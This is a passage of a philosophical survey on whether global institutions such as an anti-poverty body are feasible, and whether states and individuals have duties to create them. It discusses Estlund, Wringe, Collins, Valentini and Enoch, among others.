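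Estlund calls a requirement "concessive" if it takes some wrongdoing as given, and he thinks such requirements are secondary. If the professor accepts and writes the review, the question of what he should do given that he won't write it does not arise. But if he declines, he still ought to have accepted and written it. Some critics object that a standard that assumes no wrongdoing is meant for better people than us. In *Replies to critics* (2020), Estlund answers that it applies to actual people, as part of what they can and ought to do, although they can't work out from it alone what to do once somebody has failed.

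It also matters who is reasoning. As Southwood remarks in *The feasibility issue*, if Procrastinate will not finish a paper in time, an editor may conclude that she shouldn't send it to him, but the same fact does not equally justify Procrastinate in turning it down. Similarly, a small country may reasonably refuse to fund a body that larger countries will underfund, but a large country that refuses because it expects to default on its own contributions is using one wrong to excuse another.

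### The chance of success if agents try

Ability often comes in degrees, and philosophers have tried to measure it with probabilities. In *Political Feasibility* (2012), Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith say that a state of affairs is feasible, roughly, if we could actually bring it about. They propose two tests, which Alan Hamlin quotes in *Feasibility Four Ways* (2017). The first is all-or-nothing and excludes whatever conflicts with a hard constraint, such as a law of nature, that holds always and everywhere. The second ranks outcomes by how probable it is that agents would bring them about if they tried, given soft constraints such as the money and institutions they have. Because this test assumes that agents try, mere reluctance doesn't make an outcome less feasible. Estlund's chicken dance is highly feasible because he would almost certainly succeed if he tried.

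Here is an invented example. The probability that states try to found an anti-poverty body is 0.05. If they try, they found it with probability 0.5. Once they have founded it, it works with probability 0.8. The feasibility of a working body is the probability of success given an attempt:

0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

If no such body can appear unless states try, the forecast also has to include the probability of an attempt:

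0.05 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.02

The first result is the probability that states would end up with a working body if they tried to create one. States deciding together whether to try need this number, because the decision is theirs and they have no reason to treat it as a fact outside their control. The second result is the probability that there will be such a body at all, which is the number a charity needs when deciding whether to keep its grain stores. A critic who calls the proposal infeasible because it has a 2 per cent chance is using the second number in place of the first. A charity that sold its stores because the proposal was 40 per cent feasible would be making the opposite mistake.

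The forecast and the feasibility also change for different reasons. If a campaign doubled the probability of an attempt, the forecast would rise to 0.04, while the feasibility would stay at 0.4. A design that made the body more likely to work would raise both. If states try, the probability that they establish no body is 0.5, and the probability that they establish one that does not work is 0.1. Estlund's worry about building without complying concerns the second kind of failure, which could do more harm than establishing no body.

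Philosophers disagree about whether a probability of 0.4 is enough for the body to count as feasible. The body passes the all-or-nothing test as long as no hard constraint rules it out. Southwood and Geoffrey Brennan proposed in 2007 that something is feasible only if agents are reasonably likely to succeed if they try. In *Feasibility*, Zofia Stemplowska (2016) suggests a threshold of 50 per cent but is open to a different one. At 50 per cent, founding the body is just feasible, but founding one that works is not. Since trying might take few resources and save millions of people, the consequences of failure seem a better guide to whether states should try than any fixed threshold.

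Success does not prove that an outcome was feasible. Campaigners often argue that people once thought it infeasible to end the slave trade or create the International Criminal Court, and that both happened, so both must have been feasible. Southwood and David Wiens, in *"Actual" Does Not Imply "Feasible"*, reject this inference because people sometimes achieve by a fluke what they had no real ability to bring about. Someone with no medical training might, with extraordinary luck, perform successful heart surgery. Southwood and Wiens don't claim that the abolition of slavery was a fluke, only that success alone doesn't show it was feasible. The founding of a past institution is therefore better evidence that people were able to create it when we also know how they did so.

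### Reaching an arrangement and keeping it

The example gives the 0.8 without specifying how long the body has to work. Suppose that once it is working, it has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each year. The probability that it lasts ten years is then about 0.6, so the feasibility of a body that works for ten years is about 0.24 rather than 0.4. In a working paper, *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* (2012), Wiens lists Rawls and, for their joint work, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith among those who have suggested that an arrangement is feasible only if people can realise it stably.

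Rawls doubted redistribution across the world partly because he doubted that it would be stable. Barry and Valentini report that he thought people willingly support permanent redistribution only after the kind of intense socialisation that fellow citizens share. They reply that institutions help to shape people's motives. Europeans and Americans now combine local loyalties with national and sometimes continental ones, which may have been unthinkable a few centuries ago. Loyalties can therefore grow, but a new body might have to survive for decades before people became attached to it.

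The route to an arrangement can be objectionable even if the arrangement itself would be stable. Nagel, for example, fears that global justice would come only after a period of illegitimate global power. Barry and Valentini answer that a fair global order growing peacefully out of civil society is equally conceivable, and that it is probably impossible to say which route is more likely. That may be a good enough reason not to reject the ideal, but it is less help to a government that has to decide whether to hand powers to a particular body next year. Barry and Valentini accept that institutional designers may have reason to hold back until they have very good grounds to expect good results.

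### Obstacles to trying

A test of feasibility based on what would happen if agents tried ignores whatever stops them from trying. Southwood uses the swimmer Michael Phelps to show that this can be too harsh. In the example, Phelps has such a severe phobia of jellyfish that he cannot try to save a drowning swimmer, because there are harmless jellyfish in the water. He would easily succeed if he tried, so this test counts the rescue as feasible for him. Many people think this is mistaken, though Southwood notes that Lawford-Smith and Estlund disagree.

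Wiens objects that people often call something infeasible because nobody has the will to do it. He cites, for example, a news report in which an economist said that closing tax loopholes would be more politically feasible than raising taxes on American millionaires. Defenders of the condition about trying want to avoid excusing people like the father in Brennan and Southwood's example, who is too lazy to go to his daughter's hockey game. Wiens thinks they should first work out what feasibility is, and only then ask whether it limits our duties.

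He also doubts that the probability of success always measures an agent's power. Someone who bets on black at roulette has a 0.474 chance of doubling her money, while a bet on a dozen numbers has a 0.316 chance of tripling it. It sounds odd to call doubling the money more feasible than tripling it, since she has no influence over the wheel. The 0.5 in the invented example could likewise measure the founding states' luck more than their ability, if it mostly reflects who will win an election they cannot influence.

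Wiens instead defines feasibility in terms of resources, in which he includes money, technology, institutions and motivation. An outcome is feasible if people can get from their current resources to a stock that would let them produce it. They must be able to meet all the outcome's requirements at once. A shopper with 100 dollars can buy twenty items at 5 dollars or ten at 10 dollars, but not both. Hamlin makes a similar point about actions that are feasible one by one but not together. A group of states might be able to pay for an anti-poverty body or a climate fund, but not for both.

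Wiens allows people to invest their resources, for instance by using political will now to reform institutions that will help them solve later problems. So on his account too, the power to create an agent can count as ability. But he treats motivation as one of the resources, so a shortage of will can make creating the agent infeasible. Southwood replies that Wiens explains motivational resources by people's capacity to be motivated, which raises the original puzzle again. He adds that an outcome is not feasible merely because it could possibly happen with the resources we have, since someone could possibly win ten lotteries in a day.

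Much of this dispute matters less if people state both numbers. The economist's remark is closer to a forecast, and the father has no excuse because he would succeed if he tried. Phelps's case is still a problem because he may be unable even to try. Stemplowska suggests that a person is merely unwilling if some conceivable incentive would move her to act. Someone about to collapse from exhaustion could not stay awake for any reward, so she is unable. Stemplowska makes an exception for people who refuse because they think the act is wrong, and does not count them as unable. By this test, governments that ignore world hunger are usually unwilling, because most of them would join an anti-poverty body if membership brought enough trade or military protection.

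### When many agents have to try

In the invented example, "states try" describes what many governments do, not a single event, and no government controls the others. Southwood points out that accounts of feasibility usually presuppose an agent, while many groups in politics are not agents. Treating claims about such a group as claims about its members may not work, because every member may be able to do her part even though the group is unable to work together. Some claims about institutions may not concern any agent's action. For example, Southwood suggests that democracy might be feasible in Equatorial Guinea only through gradual changes that no individual or group agent could bring about.

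Stemplowska imagines everyone on earth who can touch their nose doing so next Tuesday. If everyone tried, they would probably all succeed, so this seems more feasible than a football team's plan to score a goal. Yet nobody could tell three billion people about it in time and get them to act together. She concludes that something is feasible only if the agents are in a position to know how to do it, or at least to know that somebody needs them to do their part.

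In her other example, two people sit in separate rooms, each with a row of 1,000 numbered buttons. They will save a life if both press the same number, but they cannot communicate. Pressing a button is easy, but saving the life is not feasible because neither knows which one to press. If they had a telephone, they could quickly agree on a number and save the life. If they had time to install one first, they could acquire that capacity, as Wringe's students do.

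Governments can already call a conference, circulate a draft treaty and ask one another what they would pay, so it is reasonably clear what trying would involve. But they cannot make one another try. Suppose that the anti-poverty body needs five governments, and that each tries with probability 0.55, independently of the others. The probability that all five try is then about 0.05, as in the original example. For the five together, the feasibility of a working body is still 0.4. But if one government tries, the probability that the other four also try is only about 0.09, and the probability of a working body is about 0.04.

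Governments do not decide independently, and the others may become more willing to join if this one offers money or publishes a draft. Calling it almost powerless would therefore be misleading, though so would telling it that it has a 40 per cent chance of creating the body. Estlund thinks that several agents who do not form a group agent can be under a plural requirement, which is not an obligation of any one of them. Whether or not he is right, a single government can call the conference and say what it would pay, so it cannot appeal to the maxim that "ought" implies "can" to excuse itself from doing so.

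## The duty to create the missing institution

Even if governments can found an anti-poverty body, that ability doesn't give them a duty to do so, just as being able to found a world chess academy doesn't oblige them to found one. Anyone who says they have a duty has to explain where it comes from, and the explanation affects which institutions the duty covers.

### Kant and Rawls

In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant argued that people who cannot avoid living side by side ought to leave the state of nature, in which they have no common law or judge. He thought this duty held even if everyone meant well. Two honest farmers may disagree about the boundary between their fields. If one puts up a fence where he believes the boundary is, he forces his private opinion on the other, and if she pulls it down, she does the same to him. Until they have a judge whom both must accept,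 their rights to the land are only provisional. Kant concluded that each may even compel the other to enter a lawful condition.

The agency objection has little force against this argument, because the absence of a judge is the reason for the duty. The duty falls on the farmers, who are able to set up a court, and it does not depend on the court making them richer or happier. Kant applied only part of this argument to states. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) he held that states also live in a lawless condition and ought to seek a lasting peace, but that others may not force a state out of that condition, because it already has a lawful constitution of its own. So a government cannot cite Kant to justify forcing an unwilling neighbour into a new international body.

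Rawls's natural duty of justice has two parts. People must support and comply with just institutions that exist and apply to them. They must also help further just arrangements "not yet established", at least when they can do so without sacrificing too much. Valentini observes that many philosophers treat this second part as a "normative bridge" between what distributive justice requires of institutions and what individuals should do where institutions are unjust or missing, but she thinks it supports less than they hope.

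The bridge is attractive because the second part applies to people who exist even when the institution does not. Nobody can tell an unbuilt anti-poverty body to distribute grain fairly, but a voter or a foreign minister can help build it. Rawls leaves unclear why people who share no institutions owe one another a new one. He argued that people who chose principles without knowing their own place in society would accept the natural duty, but he had the members of a single society in mind. Nagel, who denies that we have a duty to live in a just society with everyone, could accept that argument and still reject a duty to build a just world order.

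### From a right to food to a duty to organise

In *From Global Collective Obligations to Institutional Obligations*, Wringe (2014) argues that a starving person's right to food can place an obligation on everyone alive. He follows Martha Nussbaum, who wrote that humanity has a collective obligation to find ways of cooperating so that all human beings have decent lives. Wringe calls his argument "transcendental", meaning that it assumes the right exists and works back to what must be true if it does. The argument therefore won't persuade anyone who doubts that there is such a right. Someone who accepts the right could also say that the obligation falls only on rich states, though Wringe thinks that placing it on smaller bodies is less satisfactory.

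Wringe's reply to the objection that a crowd cannot have obligations relies partly on the idea that its members are answerable for it. Anne Schwenkenbecher thinks he conflates the crowd's duty to act with each person's duty to get the crowd organised. Wringe replies that the crowd's duty grounds the individual duties, meaning that it explains them but is not identical to them. He compares this to parents' duty to look after a young child, which falls on either parent only because it falls first on both together.

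Holly Lawford-Smith objects instead to Wringe's treating an unorganised group as a potential agent. The German army could have brought Hitler down if it had organised itself to do so, but in practice it could not, so she thinks it lacked the capacity and was not to blame. Wringe answers that the army was to blame as an institution even if no soldier was, perhaps because its structure or ethos explains why nobody in it could count on anybody else. This may be right about the army, which had a chain of command and an ethos to criticise, but it does little to support his view of humanity, because people worldwide share no chain of command or ethos.

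Suppose, though, that humanity does have the obligation. It is still unclear what a nurse in Lyon should do about it, since she cannot feed everyone. Wringe's principle "C to I" connects the collective's obligation to hers. Let C be a group that has an all-out obligation to do φ, that is, an obligation that stands after people have weighed everything. Let S be any set of actions open to C's members,

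S = {a₁, a₂, …, aₙ},

such that performing all of them together would constitute C's doing φ. Then each member whose action is in S has a pro tanto obligation to perform it. A pro tanto obligation is a real moral reason that a stronger one can outweigh, as a promise to meet a friend for lunch gives way when a stranger needs driving to hospital.

Wringe makes the individual obligations pro tanto because of a problem David Copp raised: a committee can fail in its duty even if no member does wrong. For example, a committee may owe an applicant a decision by Friday, and every member may miss the meeting for an excellent reason, such as a child in hospital. If the committee's obligation gave each member an all-out obligation to attend, at least one of them would have done wrong. On C to I, each member had a reason to attend, but something more important outweighed it.

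Wringe's argument for C to I is Kantian. Kant asked people to will as if they were making laws for a kingdom of ends, a community in which everyone treats everyone else as an end. Wringe reasons that such a lawmaker would will that every obligation be met, including those of groups. Whoever wills an end also wills the means indispensable to it. Groups can act only through their members, so the lawmaker wills that the members do what is needed to meet the group's obligation.

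The word "indispensable" matters more than Wringe allows. C to I applies to any set of actions that would achieve the goal, but if two different sets would achieve it, neither is indispensable. The lawmaker then has to will only that the members carry out one or the other. So the Kantian argument supports a narrower principle, on which members are obligated to do whatever every workable plan requires of them.

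The narrower principle may be enough for Wringe's next step, which he calls Organizational Principle 1, or "OP1". Under OP1, if a group has a stringent obligation that its members are unlikely to fulfil by acting spontaneously, each member has an obligation to promote, as far as she can, forms of organisation that would enable the group to fulfil it. Wringe reasons that if the group ought to do something, some combination of its members' actions can bring it about. Since spontaneous action will not be enough, that combination must involve organisation. Nobody outside humanity can organise humanity, so people have to do it themselves, and under C to I each of them therefore has a pro tanto obligation to help.

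Wringe calls an obligation stringent if failing to meet it would lead to many significant violations of basic rights. He takes the idea of a basic right from Henry Shue, who meant a right that people must have if their other rights are to have any point. Without a stringency requirement, people might have to set up a world state because humanity ought not to drop litter. Wringe admits that his derivation does not produce this requirement. He says instead that the duty to organise against litter exists but is so weak that other reasons nearly always outweigh it.

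A companion principle, OP2, concerns groups that already have the organisation they need. Their members have a pro tanto obligation to act through it, because changing an organisation is slow and unpredictable. Anyone who proposes a new anti-poverty body should therefore first ask whether existing agencies could do its work. Wringe doubts that present institutions allow humanity to meet its obligations. If he is right, OP1 applies instead of OP2.

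He also considers the worry that OP1 might oblige people to build something oppressive. He says that anyone who believes this must think both that only an oppressive organisation could meet the obligation and that such an organisation would not itself violate basic rights on a large scale. Few people would believe both. But founders rarely intend oppression, so the more likely danger is that they build a decent body and later officials abuse it. Anyone who has a duty to build it presumably also has a duty to guard against that abuse.

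### When either of two designs would work

Suppose five governments together ought to feed a hungry region, and each can spend its budget only once. They could create a grain reserve, which would ship grain that each government buys, or a cash fund, which would give hungry families money to buy food from local traders. Either design works if all five governments contribute. If they split their contributions between the two, both fail, because there is too little grain to be worth shipping and too little cash to attract traders.

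Under C to I, each government has a pro tanto obligation to buy grain, because buying grain belongs to a set of actions that would feed the region. For the same reason, it has a pro tanto obligation to pay cash, but it cannot do both. Wringe accepts this result, saying that only a conflict between all-out obligations would be absurd and that the two reasons will rarely be equally strong. One design may be cheaper, more obvious or more equal in how it shares the burden, or the group may have chosen it by a procedure that its members have reason to value.

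If the designs really are equally good, however, the two obligations do not help. Five governments that each picked one at random would all pick the same design with probability

2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16.

So each of them could conscientiously do one of the things that C to I gives it reason to do, and the region would still go hungry fifteen times out of sixteen.

Wringe later proposed that a member should do her part in a pattern of actions if the others are doing theirs or are likely to. This is sensible advice for the fifth government when the other four have bought grain. In *So What's My Part?*, Schulz (2023) reports Stephanie Collins's objection that if two patterns are equally likely, a member may have a duty to do something under one and a duty not to do it under the other.

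Schulz thinks this is a rather special problem and there is a more general one. Even if all five governments settle on grain, the obligation they share does not determine how much each must buy. His analogy is ten guests who together have a claim to a birthday cake. To infer that each guest should have a tenth of it, we need a further premise, which he calls a distributive scheme, such as that they should divide the cake equally. If the region needs 100,000 tonnes, the governments could buy 20,000 tonnes each, or one could buy 96,000 and the others 1,000 each. Both plans would feed the region, so C to I by itself gives the government assigned 96,000 tonnes a pro tanto obligation to buy them. Wringe can say that a weightier reason favours the equal plan, but that reason has to come from a view about fairness.

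The governments could also meet, choose a design and a division of the costs, and then carry out their decision. Going to the meeting is compatible with either design. It is not strictly indispensable, since they might match by luck, but they have no reasonable chance without something like it. The duty to organise therefore survives the test better than C to I does. The governments first owe a serious attempt to agree. This kind of argument cannot show that they must create the grain reserve in particular, however good the reserve's supporters think it is.

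### Duties to form a body that can bear the duty

Collins argues for a similar duty without assuming that a crowd can have obligations. In *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013), she accepts that only moral agents can have duties to act, and that a group is an agent only if it has enough structure. She also doubts that individuals can have a duty to do what only a group could do. Where no suitable group exists, she argues, individuals can still have "collectivisation duties", which are duties to take steps towards forming one. Once the group exists, it has the duty to act.

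Collins starts from premises close to those that critics of global justice use, and still arrives at a duty to create the missing agent. So even if a critic refutes Wringe on the obligations of crowds, governments could still have a duty to build the missing institution.

*The Tripartite Model* (2019), the first chapter of a later book by Collins, divides groups into three kinds. A "collective", such as the United Kingdom, has a rational decision procedure that can take account of moral considerations. A "coalition" has no such procedure, but its members share a goal and are disposed to work together, like conservatives in different countries who want to defend liberal democracy. Any other collection of agents is a "combination". In 2012 Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General of the United Nations, said that the international community had a duty to stop the bloodshed in Syria. Collins takes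 "the international community" to mean the world's states, which are a combination because they have different goals and no common procedure for this purpose. On her view, they cannot have a duty as a group, so Ban's statement makes better sense as a claim that each state should act in response to the others, with the aim of bringing peace.

Gendreau (2020) quotes the principle behind this reading in a review of Collins's *Group Duties*. When no other group is better able to meet a moral demand, a group's members have "a duty to be responsive to the others", so that together they produce the outcome or form a collective that can. The outcome must be important, and the group must be able to produce it. Collins counts a group as able if each member can contribute and if, once enough do, they will follow a pattern that reliably succeeds unless something unusual interferes. For a government,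 being responsive might mean offering money on condition that others match it, or answering someone else's offer.

Wringe objects that Collins treats the duty to form a group as a brute moral fact, whereas his own account can explain it. This objection seems weak. If a swimmer is drowning, the danger to her life is reason enough for a bystander to call the others over, and it adds little to say that the crowd on the beach already had an obligation. Wringe's more practical objection is that his principles, unlike Collins's, allow that several bodies might do a job better than one. But a defender of Collins could probably accept several regional anti-poverty bodies, since a duty to take steps towards creating a capable agent need not exclude creating a second one.

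The two accounts differ more in what a hungry woman can complain about while the institution does not exist. On Wringe's account, humanity is already failing to feed her. On Collins's account, nobody yet has a duty to feed her, at least where no existing agent can, and her complaint is that particular governments have refused to take steps toward creating the institution. The second complaint sounds smaller but is easier to act on, because she or her advocates can address it to a named minister.

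In *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, Björnsson argues that Collins has not shown that only groups with decision-making procedures can have duties. Collins argues that whoever fulfils a duty, and does not merely happen to do what it requires, deserves moral credit. Credit requires that the agent's motives match the moral justification of the act, and she thinks this requires a decision. Björnsson imagines Fara, who is destitute and sees a wallet that a stranger has left on the next seat. Fara never considers keeping it, and makes sure that it gets back to its owner. She has fulfilled her duty not to take the wallet, but it is odd to say that she decided not to take it.

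Collins allows for unconscious decisions, and she might say that Fara made one. Björnsson replies that if a decision can be that slight, strangers on a beach can make one too. In his example, one of them wades towards a swimmer in trouble, others follow, and they form a human chain without committing to a procedure. He adds that strangers can sometimes agree on a plan much faster than a parliament, so Collins cannot easily exclude them for being unable to decide in time.

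Björnsson also doubts that duties of responsiveness can replace the duties of groups. Suppose a small ferry would capsize if many of its passengers moved sideways together. The passengers plausibly have a duty not to capsize it. But they are sitting quietly, and none has a duty to coordinate with the others or to signal willingness to keep still. In another case, you, Kim and Jo could save a swimmer only by acting together, but none of you has any evidence of this, and Kim and Jo would refuse to help whatever you did. On Collins's account, you ought to signal your willingness because the group is able to save the swimmer. Björnsson thinks you have no such duty, since it would be odd to regret your silence after learning the facts.

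The ferry case has little bearing here, because keeping the ferry afloat does not require anyone to build anything. The case of Kim and Jo is closer, and it suggests that Collins's criteria are too generous, because a group's ability to succeed together does not show that one member's signal would help. Still, a government considering whether to propose an anti-poverty body seldom knows that every other government would refuse, and making the proposal is one of the few ways to find out.

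Björnsson's own view is that a group is obligated to do something if it is morally important and the members would ensure it, in a normal way, by caring as much as morality can demand of them. It is unclear whether the five governments satisfy this condition. If they cared enough about hunger they would certainly meet, but even sincere people can fail to agree on a design. Schwenkenbecher argues in *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations* that individuals in an unorganised group can hold a duty jointly, so that it belongs neither to a group agent nor to each of them separately. A government could conclude that it should help to organise without choosing between these views.

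### Justice as a goal and justice as a constraint

In *Natural Duties of Justice in a World of States* (2017), Meckled-Garcia objects to the suggestion that everyone has a natural duty to bring about institutions capable of distributive justice across the world. His objection does not depend on which groups can bear duties. He argues that the suggestion presupposes a teleological conception of justice, which treats justice as a goal for people to promote. Accounts that tie distributive justice to institutions most plausibly rest on a different conception, on which principles of justice apply to how an agent with special powers behaves. Assuming the teleological conception against someone who holds this other one begs the question.

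People ought to keep their promises, but nobody has a duty to make more promises so that there will be more promise-keeping. Similarly, someone might hold that a state that shapes its residents' lives through tax and property law must not leave some of them much worse off without a justification. It would not follow that anyone should create a world state so that it, too, owes people this justification.

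The reply is a good one against a natural duty to bring about global equality. If a Dutch nurse and a Kenyan nurse have no claim to equal incomes until some common authority governs them both, their unequal incomes are no reason to create that authority. A defender of global equality has to show that the nurses already have the claim. She cannot rely on Rawls's natural duty to show this, because that duty concerns just arrangements, and the dispute is over whether justice calls for such an arrangement.

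But Meckled-Garcia's critics can make the same charge against him. Anyone who infers from the absence of a suitable agent that distributive justice does not apply globally has assumed that justice is a constraint on such agents. He does argue for that conception, but it has an awkward result in Barry and Valentini's case of a failed state, where people would seem to lose their claims to equality along with their government. A defender of the conception might answer that people who once shared a state still owe each other something because of that past, but she would then have to admit that a duty of justice can remain after the agent that was supposed to carry it out is gone.

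Gilabert, in *Justice and Beneficence*, warns against settling such disputes by definition. He proposes a broad concept of duties of justice as duties to preserve or promote people's access to important goods to which they are entitled. These duties are enforceable "prima facie", meaning there is a case for making people comply, but it fails if enforcement is infeasible or too burdensome. They may be positive, requiring people to help as well as to refrain from harm. They may also be imperfect, and they may hold between people who share no state or economy. If a theorist defines justice more narrowly, Gilabert says, opponents will dispute the definition or deny that justice has the importance she claims for it.

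This concept suggests another argument for the duty to create institutions. Gilabert considers the claim that some very poor and corrupt societies cannot now eradicate severe poverty at reasonable cost. Even if this is true, their members have a duty to improve their political institutions until they can, and people in wealthier societies have a duty to help and not to obstruct them. When nobody can yet enforce or fulfil a duty, the reason for it remains, and people may have to change the circumstances so that someone can.

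But Gilabert's proposal does not refute Meckled-Garcia. A constraint theorist may say that the word "promote" in Gilabert's definition already favours those who think of justice as a goal. Gilabert can answer that "preserve" leaves room for duties not to deprive people of what is theirs, but this does not settle the argument. His definition does prevent critics from dismissing a duty to found an anti-poverty body merely because the duty is positive or leaves some discretion about how to fulfil it.

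### Protection from harm

Meckled-Garcia's rejoinder is much weaker if the institution's purpose is to protect people from harm. Most people think they owe strangers a duty not to kill or poison them, whatever institutions exist, and Nagel agrees that basic human rights and limits on war apply across borders. If people already have such a duty, they may need an institution to carry it out. They can then have a reason to build one without regarding justice as a goal.

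Suppose three countries each have a factory on the same river, and a town downstream drinks the water. The river can safely carry 100 kilograms of a chemical a day, and each factory discharges 40. Together they discharge 120 kilograms and poison the town, although the discharge from any two would be harmless. Each country could cut its discharge to 33 kilograms. But one thinks the oldest factory should be allowed more, another thinks the richest country should cut most, and none can check what the others are doing. If they set up a commission to measure the water and assign limits, they do so to stop poisoning people.

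Kant's argument about the farmers applies here too. The countries already owe the town something, but while each relies on its own judgement, they cannot settle what each must do or give the town any assurance. The duty to set up the commission follows from a constraint that the countries are under now, so constraint theorists can accept it without assuming that the world should contain as much justice as possible.

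The anti-poverty body is a harder case. Wringe starts from a right to basic necessities, and if people hold that right against everyone, creating the body is a way to honour it. Meckled-Garcia could agree that governments should create it but call their duty humanitarian, in which case the poor might have no standing to demand it. They would have a better claim on Thomas Pogge's view. As Wringe describes it, the present international economic order, including the privileges it gives sovereign states, plays an important part in violating the rights of the poor. If that is true, the governments that uphold this order resemble the owners of the factories. The comparison fails when a famine results from drought alone, and the case for the body then has to rest on a positive duty to help.

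The duty not to harm is similarly limited in the river case. It gives a fourth country that discharges nothing no reason to pay for the commission's inspectors, because that country is not poisoning the town. Anyone who thinks it should pay has to argue that people owe strangers protection from harm that others cause. This could count as a duty of justice under Gilabert's concept, but the fourth country may reply that the three polluters should pay first.

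## What is required when others will not help to build it

A government that wants to help found an anti-poverty body will probably find that many others do not. Philosophers who rely on Rawls's natural duty of justice tend to assume that it should still do its fair share, and perhaps more if lives are at stake. Valentini rejects both assumptions in her article on that duty (published online in 2017 and in print in 2021). She argues that the natural duty requires less of anyone the more an injustice results from people's refusal to comply.

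### Fair shares

Valentini compares three settings. Sweden Plus is an imaginary state that secures all its citizens' social and economic rights. She describes the United Kingdom as a legitimate state that could secure these rights more fully than it does, citing an official estimate that about 4.6 million people there live in persistent poverty. The Global Arena is the world as a whole, where no institution can secure these rights for everyone.

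In Sweden Plus, citizens do what distributive justice requires of them by obeying the law. In the United Kingdom they also have to help reform the state. If taxes on the rich are too low, for example, justice requires a rich woman to campaign for better tax laws. It does not require her to give money to a poor neighbour, because the principle applies first of all to the state. Nobody can change the law alone, so each citizen owes a fair share of the work and the cost. In the Global Arena, people and governments owe a fair share of the work of building the missing institutions.

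Valentini then drops the assumption that others will do their part. John, a shopkeeper, comes to think that his country treats its poor unjustly. His fair share of the cost of reform is part of his income, and paying it would delay a refurbishment that would bring customers into his shop. But reform needs a critical mass of supporters, and John can be virtually certain that few other people will pay. Valentini thinks it would be inefficient and unfair to insist that he waste his money, so he is permitted to do nothing. She says the same of a small country that would have to put off work on its own infrastructure to help pay for new global authorities, when its partners are obviously going to pull out.

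John's duty lapses because so many others refuse to help, and their refusal also keeps the injustice in place. Valentini therefore concludes that justice demands least where injustice is greatest. This conclusion does not cover injustice with other causes. After an earthquake, a state may fall far short of securing its citizens' rights even though nearly all of them are eager to help, and justice could then demand a great deal of each.

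Valentini also allows exceptions. A reasonable person must be able to foresee the failure with a high degree of certainty, so John cannot excuse himself merely because he doubts that reform will succeed. He should also signal that he is willing to do his share, unless doing so is clearly pointless. Otherwise a country full of willing people might do nothing because each believed the others were unwilling. People who helped cause an injustice may have to campaign against it even when the campaign will fail, if this is the most credible way to express regret.

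The exception for regret could matter in relations between states. If Pogge is right that rich governments uphold an economic order that harms the poor, those governments may have to keep proposing reforms they expect to fail. A hungry person may see little value in this duty, since governments can fulfil it without getting her any food.

### Paying for those who refuse

Sometimes only a minority refuse to help, and the others could make up for them. Valentini imagines a fairly good university whose contracts are so rigid that nobody covers for an absent colleague, so students occasionally miss a class or get their marks late. Seventy per cent of the staff do their fair share of campaigning for better contracts and thirty per cent do nothing, but the seventy per cent could still succeed with manageable extra effort. Valentini denies that they owe the students this effort. The students have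 a complaint against the university, and especially against the thirty per cent, but the other staff have already done what they owed the students.

Her answer would be different if staff already had an understanding that they stand in for one another. If Tom then failed to attend a meeting about reforming the marking system, Sam would owe it to the students to go instead. In Valentini's view, people have a duty of justice to do more than their fair share only if something like a contract or a role gives others the standing to demand it. Citizenship can be such a role where people see it as a commitment to make up for one another's failures. She suspects that people in the United Kingdom don't see it this way.

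Nobody can hold a role in an institution that does not exist. Suppose that Denmark refuses to pay its share of founding just global institutions, and that the United States could save many lives by paying a little more than its own share. The United States cannot owe the extra payment as a member of an organisation that nobody has founded. The United Nations does exist, but Valentini finds it far-fetched that membership commits states, many of them hostile to one another, to covering for each other. So the United States has no duty of justice to pay Denmark's part. She argues that the number of lives at stake can make a duty weightier but does not give anyone the standing to demand its performance.

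The United States may still have a duty of beneficence to pay, because founding an institution may be the best way to help people in need. The poor should then be grateful to the United States, and their complaint is against Denmark. Valentini adds that anyone who forces others to do more than their fair share, even justifiably, should apologise to them, and that ideally those who refused should provide compensation.

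Much of this depends on what rights the poor have. Valentini assumes that they have a right to each agent's fair share and no more. Wringe holds that a starving person has a right to food against everyone. Someone who agrees with Wringe could answer that the starving person still has this right after the United States has contributed its share, and may demand more from whoever can supply it. The university example doesn't refute this, because students surely don't have a right against everyone to have their work marked promptly.

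### How one agent's wrongdoing changes what others ought to do

People cannot escape a duty by predicting that they will break it. But David Enoch (2018), in *Against Utopianism*, points out that one person's predictable wrongdoing may change what other people ought to do. For example, Professor Procrastinate ought to accept an invitation to write a review and write it on time, but if an assistant decides for him and knows that he won't write it, the assistant ought to decline.

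Wrongdoing can also create duties for others. A child is drowning in a pool, and you can swim well enough to save him. If a lifeguard is on duty, perhaps you need not jump in, but you must if you know that she will stay in her chair. Enoch thinks that whether she is breaking a duty by staying there is irrelevant to your decision, and that it would be inappropriate to stop and ask. His general principle, which he calls "Merely Circumstances", is that the expected behaviour of third parties affects what someone ought to do in the same way as any other fact about the situation, whether or not that behaviour is wrong.

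On this principle, other people's refusal to help can increase or reduce a person's duties, depending on what she can achieve without them. You can save the child without the lifeguard, but John cannot reform the tax system without his fellow citizens, and few governments could found a global institution without the others.

Enoch and Valentini can agree that the United States ought to pay Denmark's part, but they may disagree about whether it matters why Denmark has not paid. On Valentini's account, the poor could demand the extra money if a flood had ruined Denmark, because Denmark's fair share would presumably shrink and that of the United States would grow. They could not demand it if Denmark simply refused to pay. On Enoch's principle, the reason for the shortfall does not in itself change what the United States should do. He allows that it may affect which attitudes are appropriate,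 so his view is compatible with Valentini's point about gratitude.

Valentini also needs an answer to Liam Murphy, whose view Enoch discusses. Murphy holds that beneficence never requires people to give more than they would have to give if everyone did their part, because it would be unfair for them to have to do what others failed to do. If he is right, beneficence cannot make up for the limits of justice, and the United States may stop at its fair share while people starve. Enoch replies that the unfairness is between the donors. Each donor, as an individual, also faces someone in desperate need, and may have duties to that person that do not depend on dividing the burden fairly. This seems right at least where the extra burden is small, as when a bystander can easily save a drowning child whom the lifeguard is too lazy to help.

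Estlund, whom Enoch was criticising, accepts that people should take others' expected wrongdoing into account. But he denies that justice is only a matter of doing so, because the institutions that suit a society of incurable racists would hardly be just.

### The trapped couple and the two doctors

In Valentini's cases so far, someone is clearly at fault. Her next case is more troubling. A couple are visiting a cave when a boulder rolls down the mountain and blocks the entrance. Some tourists picnicking outside could easily move the boulder together, but it would be futile and possibly harmful for any of them to try without the rest. None of them is disposed to help, and they all know this about one another. The oxygen runs low, and by the time a local rescue team frees the couple hours later, they have brain damage.

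According to Valentini, each tourist had a duty to push the boulder only if the others would push too. Since they wouldn't, none of them broke a duty to help. She agrees that they are bad people, but compares them to Jack, who is so callous that he would let a child drown. If Jack never comes across a drowning child, he never breaks the duty to save one.

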